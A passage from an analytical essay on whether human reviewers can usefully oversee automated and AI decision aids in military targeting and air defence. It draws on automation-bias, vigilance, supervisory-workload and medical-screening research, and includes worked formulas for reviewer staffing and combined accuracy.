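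Even these rates understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because they include people who already agreed with it. Each aircraft was either friendly or hostile, so anyone whose first answer was wrong had no reason to change it. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, wrong advice led the public to abandon a right answer about 35 per cent of the time and the cadets about 10 per cent. These estimates are rough, since the test rounds were harder than the practice rounds, but they suggest a larger gap between the groups than the original rates do.

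The aversion figures have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues say they selected trials where the advice contradicted the respondent, but their totals match the number of all easy trials in which an algorithm gave advice. For example, 702 people each did five easy rounds, and an algorithm advised in 45 per cent of them, which gives about 1,580 trials. If the advice was correct in half the trials, both groups "rejected" correct advice about nine times in ten. Many of these people had probably identified the aircraft correctly and kept their answer after the algorithm confirmed it.

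The experiment therefore gives little support for the claim that aversion was far more common than automation bias, or that cadets were as averse as the public. A fair measure of aversion would include only people who first answered wrongly and then received correct advice. The cadets probably had fewer such cases, so similar overall percentages could hide a difference in how willing each group was to accept correction.

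### Did training protect the cadets?

Many military writers expect training to improve trust calibration. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023) argue in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* that operators should learn about the machine's limits and their own habits of trust, as aircrew learn when to believe their instruments. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, which includes AI for all cadets, may explain their results, but say they cannot prove it.

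One encouraging result is that cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), while the matched public barely distinguished between the two. Testing is a reasonable signal of reliability, but tested and untested advisers were equally likely to be wrong here, so the experiment did not test whether cadets could track actual reliability.

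The cadets' skill at the task may explain more. During practice they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified only 52 per cent, and guessing would have scored 50. People who are guessing have no good reason to prefer their own answer to an algorithm's, especially if the algorithm is well tested. Some of the behaviour counted as automation bias was therefore sensible for people who could not do the task.

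After Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, cadets still had about 60 per cent lower odds of following wrong advice than the public. But five practice rounds are a poor measure of skill. Guessing alone would produce scores with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and the standard deviation of the public's scores was 25. Most of the variation in the public's scores could have been luck, so adjusting for practice scores may have removed little of the real difference in skill.

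Knowledge of AI is a weak explanation for the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets scored 0.41 on AI background and the public 0.25, but in the regression this index did not predict who followed wrong advice. The nine-country curve also does not clearly predict that cadets would do better. In that study's raw averages, reliance peaks at a score of about 0.2, which would put the cadets past the peak, but the fitted model's coefficients put the peak at about 0.42, almost exactly the cadets' score. The scores are only loosely comparable, because Kahn and colleagues changed how they calculated the index.

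The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to training. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three more years of exposure to AI tools. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because identifying the aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is a fair point about the task, but attitudes to an algorithm's advice could still have changed. The public sample came from nine countries and was 43 per cent male, while the cadets were 72 per cent male. West Point also selects its students, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

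A better test would randomly assign some cadets to take the AI course earlier than others, and give both groups the aircraft task after the first group has taken the course but before the second has. Until then, the safest conclusion is that the future officers in this study followed wrong advice less often than the comparison group, for reasons that may include training.

Training can also increase reliance. Lee and See cite an experiment by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did. The Patriot crews' training had taught them to trust the system. If West Point's education did help the cadets, it was probably because of its content, and other military courses may not have the same effect.

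### Other evidence on bias and aversion

Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Other recent research with soldiers has mainly examined attitudes. Lushenko and Sparrow studied American cadets' views of future war in 2024. In 2025, Lushenko ran a conjoint experiment in the US military, in which people judged descriptions that varied in several features at once. In *Trust or Bust*, Cools and Maathuis (2024) reviewed about 45 papers on autonomous weapons from 2013 to 2023 and classed 26 as position papers and only three as surveys.

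Most of what researchers know about reliance comes from civilian tasks and may not fully apply to weapons. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, pointed out that earlier experiments had not compared trust across domains within a single study.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated decisions to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty while a robot offered its opinion. The robot disagreed at random, but participants were easily swayed and reversed their identifications. They responded similarly whether the robot was physically present or on a screen, but trusted the most human-looking version modestly more than the least human-looking one. This extra trust was miscalibrated, because the robot's appearance had no bearing on whether its advice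 was right. Lee and See report a similar effect in target detection, where more realistic images led people to rely more on the machine's cues.

Experience does not reliably protect people from automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias* cites a mammogram study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's recommendation. But it also cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. An operator might therefore be good at rejecting bad advice and still miss problems the machine fails to flag.

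The aircraft experiments could not detect that second problem, because respondents could revise an answer only after receiving advice. They also had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a Patriot operator sees the system's label from the start. In the targeting cell, the equivalent of an omission is a launcher that the software never nominates, and the cadets' results do not show how often they would notice one.

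The accuracy of the advice also matters. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In the aircraft experiments, half of the advice was wrong. A military aid that inaccurate would probably never enter service. One that was right 99 times in 100 would give its operators much less reason to stay alert for the one error, so the cadets' low error rate should not be used to predict how often those operators would err.

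According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs against automation bias encourage people to question the system's output and verify it independently. Explanations can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding, especially for people who know little about AI.

Operators can also rely on a machine too much because their organisation requires it. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator following them would make the same mistakes as a biased operator, and researchers could not identify the cause from a questionnaire about trust.

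## How much can one operator watch, and for how long?

Calibrated trust helps only if the operator is paying attention when the machine goes wrong. Policy on autonomous weapons often assumes that someone will be. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes three practical control measures that states have discussed at the United Nations: limits on the weapon, limits on where it is used, and human interaction with it during use. The third includes supervising and overriding the weapon, so it depends on how much a supervisor can take in.

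### Long watches

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth observed that radar operators detected fewer targets the longer they kept watch, as *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* recounts. He then studied this decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, in laboratory tasks such as watching a clock-like pointer for an occasional double step.

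*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of research on how performance declines during sustained monitoring. Mackworth found that performance reliably declined after the first half hour, whether people were watching or listening. A telephone call, a half-hour break, or feedback on how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

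Operators who report fewer targets may have become worse at telling targets from the background, or they may want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the average strength of evidence from targets and from the background, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is how strong the evidence must be before the operator reports a target.

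Suppose an operator has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and reports anything more than 1 standard deviation above the average background. If the evidence is normally distributed, the operator detects 84 per cent of targets and raises a false alarm on 16 per cent of non-targets. Raising the criterion to 1.5 standard deviations cuts detections to 69 per cent and false alarms to 7 per cent. If sensitivity drops by a fifth instead, detections fall to 73 per cent but false alarms stay at 16 per cent. A supervisor who counts only missed targets could not tell whether the operator had raised the criterion or lost sensitivity.

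Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which cause matters more. Early experiments by Broadbent and Gregory pointed to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. In the 1970s Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity fell only when items arrived quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard. But See and colleagues' 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks. Klein and Feltmate add that observers may simply stop attending for a while, which would be hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two causes. The question was still open when *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) surveyed the field.

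An air-defence unit can shorten watches and add breaks without knowing which explanation is right, because these help in either case. The explanation matters more when the unit chooses a new display. A clearer display could help an operator who struggles to tell two tracks apart, but it would do little for one who has stopped looking.

### Rare events

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 1960s experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, observers saw a row of six discs every two seconds and looked for rows in which one disc was slightly larger. The share of rows containing a target ranged from 2 to 36 per cent. As targets became more common, observers detected a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms. People who expect few targets seem to need stronger evidence before they report one.

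Treating an ambiguous row as empty is a reasonable way to reduce total mistakes when only one row in 50 contains a target, because the row is probably empty. It is a poor policy when a miss does far more harm than a second look, as it does for a crew watching for the one friendly jet that the computer has labelled as a missile.

The same problem affects the search for targets that software has missed. In the invented example of 1,000 vehicles, the software nominated about 38 and missed two of the 20 rocket launchers. Only about one in 480 of the other 962 vehicles would be a launcher. That is almost ten times rarer than targets were in the hardest condition of the disc experiment, and better software would make launchers rarer still.

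An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm isn't working. Bainbridge (1983) raised this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She also doubted two common remedies. Making operators keep a log does not guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Adding artificial failures gives operators more to detect, but makes them distrust the machine.

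Bainbridge thought that even a highly motivated person could not watch a source of information that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. That claim is stronger than the vigilance experiments justify, because they show that detection declines but does not stop completely. She was still right to conclude that a safety plan should not depend on one person noticing every rare fault throughout a long shift.

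### Losing track of the situation

An operator can be awake and looking at the screen but still not understand what is happening. In *Out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, and then made the system fail. Low situation awareness went with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought people probably lost awareness because they had gone from actively working out the situation to passively receiving the machine's answer. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they kept.

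*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) reports a similar comparison for weapon release. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Partial and full automation both reduced tracking error compared with manual control. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. This supports leaving the release decision to the pilot, but it does not show that pilots would reject a wrong target.

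In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley describes an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to know enough to take over. A more reliable machine can still be safer overall, even if its operator is much worse at catching errors. Suppose a machine makes ten errors in 1,000 cases and its operator catches eight, so two get through. If a better machine makes one error in 1,000 cases and its less attentive operator has a one-in-five chance of catching it, an average of 0.8 get through. But an army would be wrong to assume that the operator's old catch rate still applied to the new machine.

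### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge argued more broadly that automation can make the human job harder. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate everything they can and leave the rest to the operators, often with little support. Operators also have to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the task is most difficult.

An operator who takes over after years of monitoring may be out of practice. Bainbridge describes how an experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. When the process starts to swing, an operator who has lost this skill can't easily tell whether the fault or their own correction caused it.

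Knowledge of the current situation also takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over without warning has only the information they can gather in the moment. Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds. She argued that the plant should not be built if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

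The computer's decisions are also hard to monitor because organisations install it to weigh more factors than a person can, faster and by more precise criteria. The person therefore cannot check its reasoning in real time, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge suggested that if people must check decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed people can follow, even if this is less efficient. A targeting cell would then have to accept a slower or simpler ranking method so that analysts could reconstruct why a truck was ranked first.

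Bainbridge also warned that the first generation of supervisors may make an automated system look better than it is, since they bring skills from years of manual work that their successors will not have had the chance to learn. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely intervene. The US Army did the opposite with Patriot after 1991. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a reassessment almost three decades after her paper, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

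### Does more automation make failures worse?

Bainbridge made her case mostly from examples, but later researchers tested it by comparing degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis of 18 such experiments, led by Linda Onnasch in 2014, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. In the meta-analysis, a system is more automated if the machine does more within one of the four stages, from acquiring information to acting, or takes on a later stage.

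For each experiment, Onnasch's team ranked the conditions once by degree of automation and once by people's results, then calculated the rank correlation between the two. A rank correlation runs from −1, when the two orders are exactly opposite, to 1, when they are identical. The averages were as follows.

| Measure | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Routine performance | 0.51 |
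| Performance after people had to take over | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by operators | −0.24 |

This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. It was strongest when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose the action. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after operators took over. The second figure appears to rest on only two experiments, so it is weak support for a precise boundary. It is still a reason to be cautious about switching a missile-defence battery from semi-automatic to automatic mode, where the computer decides whether to fire.

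Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, tested professional crews using computerised procedures in a nuclear plant simulation and found no sign of the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the plant failed, not the computerised procedures, and that automation that helps operators manage faults might well improve their response to such a failure. They also point out that the crews' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect, and that eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference.

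The reply is convincing about that experiment, but it doesn't show that the effect occurs among professionals. Wickens and colleagues accept that this is still unknown. The effect is also untested for generative AI, which can automate all four stages at once, according to *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026).

The meta-analysis used rankings, so it doesn't show how much worse people became. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) gives one estimate. In the study, 204 students managed simulated air traffic, with a median of eight aircraft in the sector at once. For half the students, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students judged whether the pair would come too close. For the other half, the automation resolved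 the conflicts itself. Each version missed six of the 30 conflicts.

The two groups caught a similar share of the missed conflicts. Students with the more automated version raised fewer false alarms but took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts. That delay might not matter in a targeting cell that has hours to review a strike, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute.

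### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Armies want one operator to supervise several drones, and a simple formula gives the upper limit. It uses two quantities defined by Crandall (2009). Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can be expected to perform acceptably without the operator. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must then spend on it to restore or maintain good performance.

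Each vehicle therefore goes through a cycle lasting NT + IT. The operator can attend to one vehicle after another during that cycle, spending IT on each, so the largest number of vehicles is

N = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

If a drone can be left alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one person can supervise five, or three if each needs 30 seconds of attention. A hand-flown drone has a neglect time close to zero, so the formula gives one drone per pilot, however skilled the pilot is.

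With five drones, the operator in the first example is busy for all 75 seconds of every cycle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Four drones would occupy this operator 80 per cent of the time and three would take 60 per cent, so three is the more realistic number.

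Cummings and Mitchell also argue that the formula leaves out the time vehicles spend waiting. A vehicle waits while the operator works out what to do about it, which they count as part of IT. It may also have to queue while the operator deals with another vehicle, or wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. They add these last two delays together as WT:

N = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

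An average wait of 15 seconds reduces the first example from five drones to three, the same as doubling the interaction time.

To measure the delays, the researchers had 12 people supervise four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. Nine were officers or trainee officers, and nine had flying experience, but none had operated drones in service. Each participant used one of four displays. The simplest was a table of times and targets, and the second showed the same information as a timeline. The third also warned of busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. The fourth armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the participant vetoed this within 30 seconds.

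Unnoticed problems caused 63 per cent of the waiting when the mission plan needed few changes and 72 per cent when it needed many. Participants forgot to fire and left drones circling, or let them fly into threatened areas. When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured delays from the busier missions into the formula, the predicted number of drones fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. Automatic firing helped, producing the smallest fall, but participants still overlooked drones that needed attention.

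Unexpectedly, participants whose display recommended schedule changes became preoccupied with fixing the busy periods it predicted and neglected what their drones were doing at that moment. In the busier missions, their drones waited significantly longer in queues than those of participants with automatic firing.

These percentages are a poor guide for staffing a real unit. Only three people used each display, and each had four drones. Queues grow with the fleet, so delays would be different with two drones or ten. The formula also assumes that the drones are identical and work independently. An operator who commands a coordinated group as one might need less time per drone, but would probably know less about each. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a forecast.

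### How many reviewers does a targeting cell need?

The same reasoning applies to people reviewing nominations. If software sends a targeting cell 60 nominations an hour and each takes three minutes to review, the cell has 180 minutes of work every hour. Three reviewers can do it only if they never pause. To keep each reviewer busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, or 42 minutes an hour, the cell needs 180/42, or 4.3, reviewers, which means five.

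Nominations arrive at irregular intervals, so the spare time also prevents queues. The next table uses a standard queueing model in which nominations arrive at random and review times vary widely around three minutes.

| Reviewers | Time busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | Grows without limit |
| 4 | 75% | 1.5 minutes |
| 5 | 60% | 21 seconds |
| 6 | 50% | 6 seconds |

Breaks increase the number of reviewers needed. If each reviewer has ten minutes off every hour, 70 per cent of the remaining 50 minutes is 35 minutes, and the cell needs six people. Staffing six posts around the clock takes at least 26 people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for leave, illness or training.

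The air traffic experiment suggests that a cell using fewer people risks missing more of the automation's errors. When students reported a workload one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, their odds of catching a conflict that the automation had missed fell by a factor of 1.75. The odds fell by a factor of 1.4 with an extra point of fatigue. Griffiths and colleagues had found no effect of workload in an earlier experiment, so the size of the workload effect is uncertain.

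Some designers propose adaptive automation, which gives the machine more work when the operator is overloaded and returns it when the load falls. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* combined studies from 2000 to 2025 in settings relevant to industry and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload, with moderate gains in performance and safety. Designers would need to use it carefully in a weapon, because the operator would have to keep track of which tasks the machine was doing, and confusion over modes contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown.

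A cell can also cope with more nominations by spending less time on each. If the software's output doubled to 120 an hour and the cell still had five reviewers, they could spend at most 105 seconds on each nomination and stay within the 70 per cent limit. Review time would fall by more than 40 per cent, even though no commander had ordered the cut.

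## Does a human check make the decision better?

Reviewers are worth their cost only if their decisions improve on the software's. For a yes-or-no decision, a short formula gives the answer. Let a be the machine's accuracy, s the chance that the reviewer keeps correct advice, and d the chance that the reviewer overturns wrong advice. The accuracy of the two together is

a·s + (1 − a)·d

Suppose the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, and the reviewer keeps 96 per cent of its correct advice and overturns 60 per cent of its wrong advice. Together they are right 94.2 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the machine alone. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 30 of the machine's 50 errors but wrongly overturns 38 of its 950 correct answers. A reviewer who kept 99 per cent of the correct advice would wrongly overturn only nine or ten, and the combined accuracy would rise to 97.05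 per cent.

Review therefore raises accuracy when the reviewer corrects more answers than they spoil:

(1 − a)·d > a·(1 − s)

Human reviewers find it harder to improve on a machine's decisions as the machine becomes more accurate. If a machine is right 99 per cent of the time and the reviewer wrongly rejects 1 per cent of its correct advice, the reviewer must catch 99 per cent of its errors to break even. A reviewer who ignores the machine's advice is right equally often whether that advice is good or bad, so they help only if they are more accurate than the machine. A less accurate reviewer can still help, but only by accepting most of the advice and overruling it where they have information the machine lacks.

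### When some mistakes are worse than others

Accuracy weights every mistake equally, which is seldom reasonable when the decision is whether to kill someone. Suppose the 1,000 cases are nominations in a targeting cell, and 50 of them are civilian vehicles. With the less careful reviewer, the cell loses 38 real targets but spares 30 civilian vehicles. Review lowers accuracy, but it is still worthwhile if a wrongful strike is more than about 1.3 times (38/30) as bad as a lost target. If it is ten times as bad, review cuts the total harm by more than half.

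Human review can also do more harm than good. If the 1,000 cases are tracks that an air-defence battery has labelled as ballistic missiles, the same reviewer would hold fire on 38 real missiles to spare 30 aircraft. When each missile is likely to kill more people than a mistaken shot would, the crew needs to be much more reluctant to overrule the machine, or much better at telling missiles from aircraft.

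### Experiments with people, AI and both

The largest body of evidence on whether people and AI do better together comes from civilian experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in a targeting cell.

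Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Combinations also did worse than the better of the two alone in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), a category that would include approving or refusing a target. They seemed to do better in tasks where people created something, such as text or images (g = 0.19), although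 that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

One set of experiments used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 and the two together 90, which means that people corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. The formula points to another cause, since a weaker machine leaves more errors to correct and fewer right answers to spoil.

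Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier study. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone, so the second figure is based on much less data. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although these studies also differed in other ways.

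The experiments may underestimate how well people do once they have had time to learn how their machine behaves. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Participants in the typical study did 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no information about whether their answers were right. When studies gave people AI explanations but not the right answers, human–AI combinations did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.31). When studies gave both, combinations tended to do better than that partner (g = 0.3). But only 24 comparisons included both explanations and right answers, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about them may explain the difference.

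### Radiologists with wrong advice

Medicine offers better evidence than most fields because doctors can often find out later whether a decision was right. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

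*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the results by level of experience. The last column of the table below applies the formula to the 40 later mammograms, where the suggestions were right 70 per cent of the time.

| Radiologists | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
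| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Only the most experienced group matched the accuracy of the suggestions, and they still got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The scale has several categories, so a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose a wrong rating. The comparison with 70 per cent is also artificial, because the researchers chose how often the suggestions would be wrong.

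Radiologists are also likely to miss cancers that the AI does not mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment at the University of Nottingham in which ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. In the cancer cases that the tool missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71 per cent without the tool to 39 per cent with it. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly less visual attention to these cases when readers used the tool.

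False alarms were less harmful in that experiment. When the tool marked healthy tissue, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of the cases, compared with 21 per cent unaided. But *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers, found that inexperienced readers called 63 per cent of scans unremarkable without AI and 23 per cent when the AI raised a false alarm. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63 per cent in both cases.

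The Nottingham result gives a targeting cell reason not to rely on reviewers to notice what the software missed. It gives less reason to worry about wrong nominations, because a nomination at least directs the reviewer to something they can examine. But the study had only ten readers and used cases chosen to include many AI errors, so it cannot predict how often either mistake would occur in practice.

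### Do doctors lose their skill?

Bainbridge's warning that people get out of practice when machines do the work may also apply to doctors. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined this at four Polish centres that introduced AI for finding polyps in late 2021. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

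The proportion of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

It is hard to be sure that AI caused the fall. No comparison group of doctors worked without AI over the same months, and the mix of patients changed, although the result held after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The doctors were also busier, with 795 colonoscopies in the study before AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against blaming AI alone. The number of advanced adenomas,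 the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy did not change.

A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 per cent before AI to 39.5 per cent with it, then fell to 36.3 per cent after its removal. The last figure was not significantly different from the first once the researchers adjusted for other factors. Among experienced doctors, the share changed little, from 28.3 per cent before AI to 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards.

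The Norwegian trial does not rule out the Polish result, because its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points. The Polish doctors also alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians worked through one period at a time. Frequent switching might encourage doctors to wait for a prompt that isn't coming, but neither study tested this.

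Even if the fall was real, three months is a short time to lose a skill that took decades to build, so a change in habits or attention seems more likely. Such a change would be easier to reverse, but it would still matter to a military unit that has to operate without its software because of jamming.

### Screening trials where AI helped

Results from large screening trials are more favourable. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) analysed almost 106,000 women in Sweden's MASAI trial, who were randomly assigned to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the AI marked suspicious areas.

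Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those that screening missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 compared with 1.76 per 1,000 women). Radiologists also had fewer mammograms to read.

This result is compatible with those of the experiments with wrong advice. Dratsch's team made 30 per cent of the suggestions wrong to measure how people respond to errors. If errors are rare in practice, radiologists can follow most of the wrong suggestions and still find more cancers overall than they would without AI. The MASAI trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists alone, so it does not show that the radiologists improved on the AI.

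Other trials have divided the work differently. In the Spanish AITIC trial, nobody read the scans that AI classified as low risk. According to a summary on cancer.fr, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6 per cent and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but the clinics called back 14.8 per cent more women for further tests. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the British GEMINI study, which used AI as an additional check. Two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have called back, senior readers reviewed her mammogram.

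The British arrangement avoids much of the problem in the Nottingham experiment, because the absence of an AI flag cannot influence the first two readers. It uses the machine to check people, which reverses the usual arrangement in targeting. It also saves none of the first two readers' time, so an army that bought software to process more footage with fewer analysts would still need two analysts to review all of it.

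England began a much larger trial in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Can a rule requiring oversight do harm?

Governments often allow officials to use an algorithm if a person oversees it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) argues that such rules can make matters worse. Legislators assume that the overseer will catch the algorithm's mistakes, but few have checked whether people can do this. If people can't, the rule makes a flawed algorithm acceptable and reduces scrutiny of it. The agency and the supplier can then blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

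The invented example of 1,000 vehicles shows how this could happen even with a careful reviewer, who cut the wrong targets from about 20 to about 4. If that reassured commanders enough to use the software on ten times as many vehicles, about 40 wrong targets would get through. The check would work as well as before, but the army would make twice as many wrongful strikes as it would have by using the software unchecked on the original 1,000.

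The screening trials are one reply to Green, since they show that people and AI can work together safely in at least some arrangements. Another reply is that a rule could set conditions for oversight instead of only requiring someone to be present. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on work by Sterz and colleagues, who think an overseer is effective only if they have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire but had too little information to recognise that they should.

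Faas and colleagues also asked small groups of experts to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. This is sensible if the overseer knows those weaknesses, but it leaves unexpected errors in the cases nobody checks.

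These replies weaken the claim that oversight fails in general, but not Green's main point. The screening programmes measured whether their arrangement worked, and a rule that simply requires a human reviewer does not require any such measurement. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies show that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and then submit this case for public approval. Public approval would be difficult for secret targeting software, but an army could still require the evidence.

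### What carries over to combat

That evidence would be much harder for an army to collect than for a hospital. When radiologists call a woman back, a biopsy can show whether she has cancer. If they clear her, doctors can track whether cancer appears before her next screening. When a targeting cell approves a strike, analysts may later learn what was hit, unless the wreckage is unrecognisable or out of reach. When the cell rejects a vehicle nominated as a target, the vehicle usually drives away and nobody finds out what it was.

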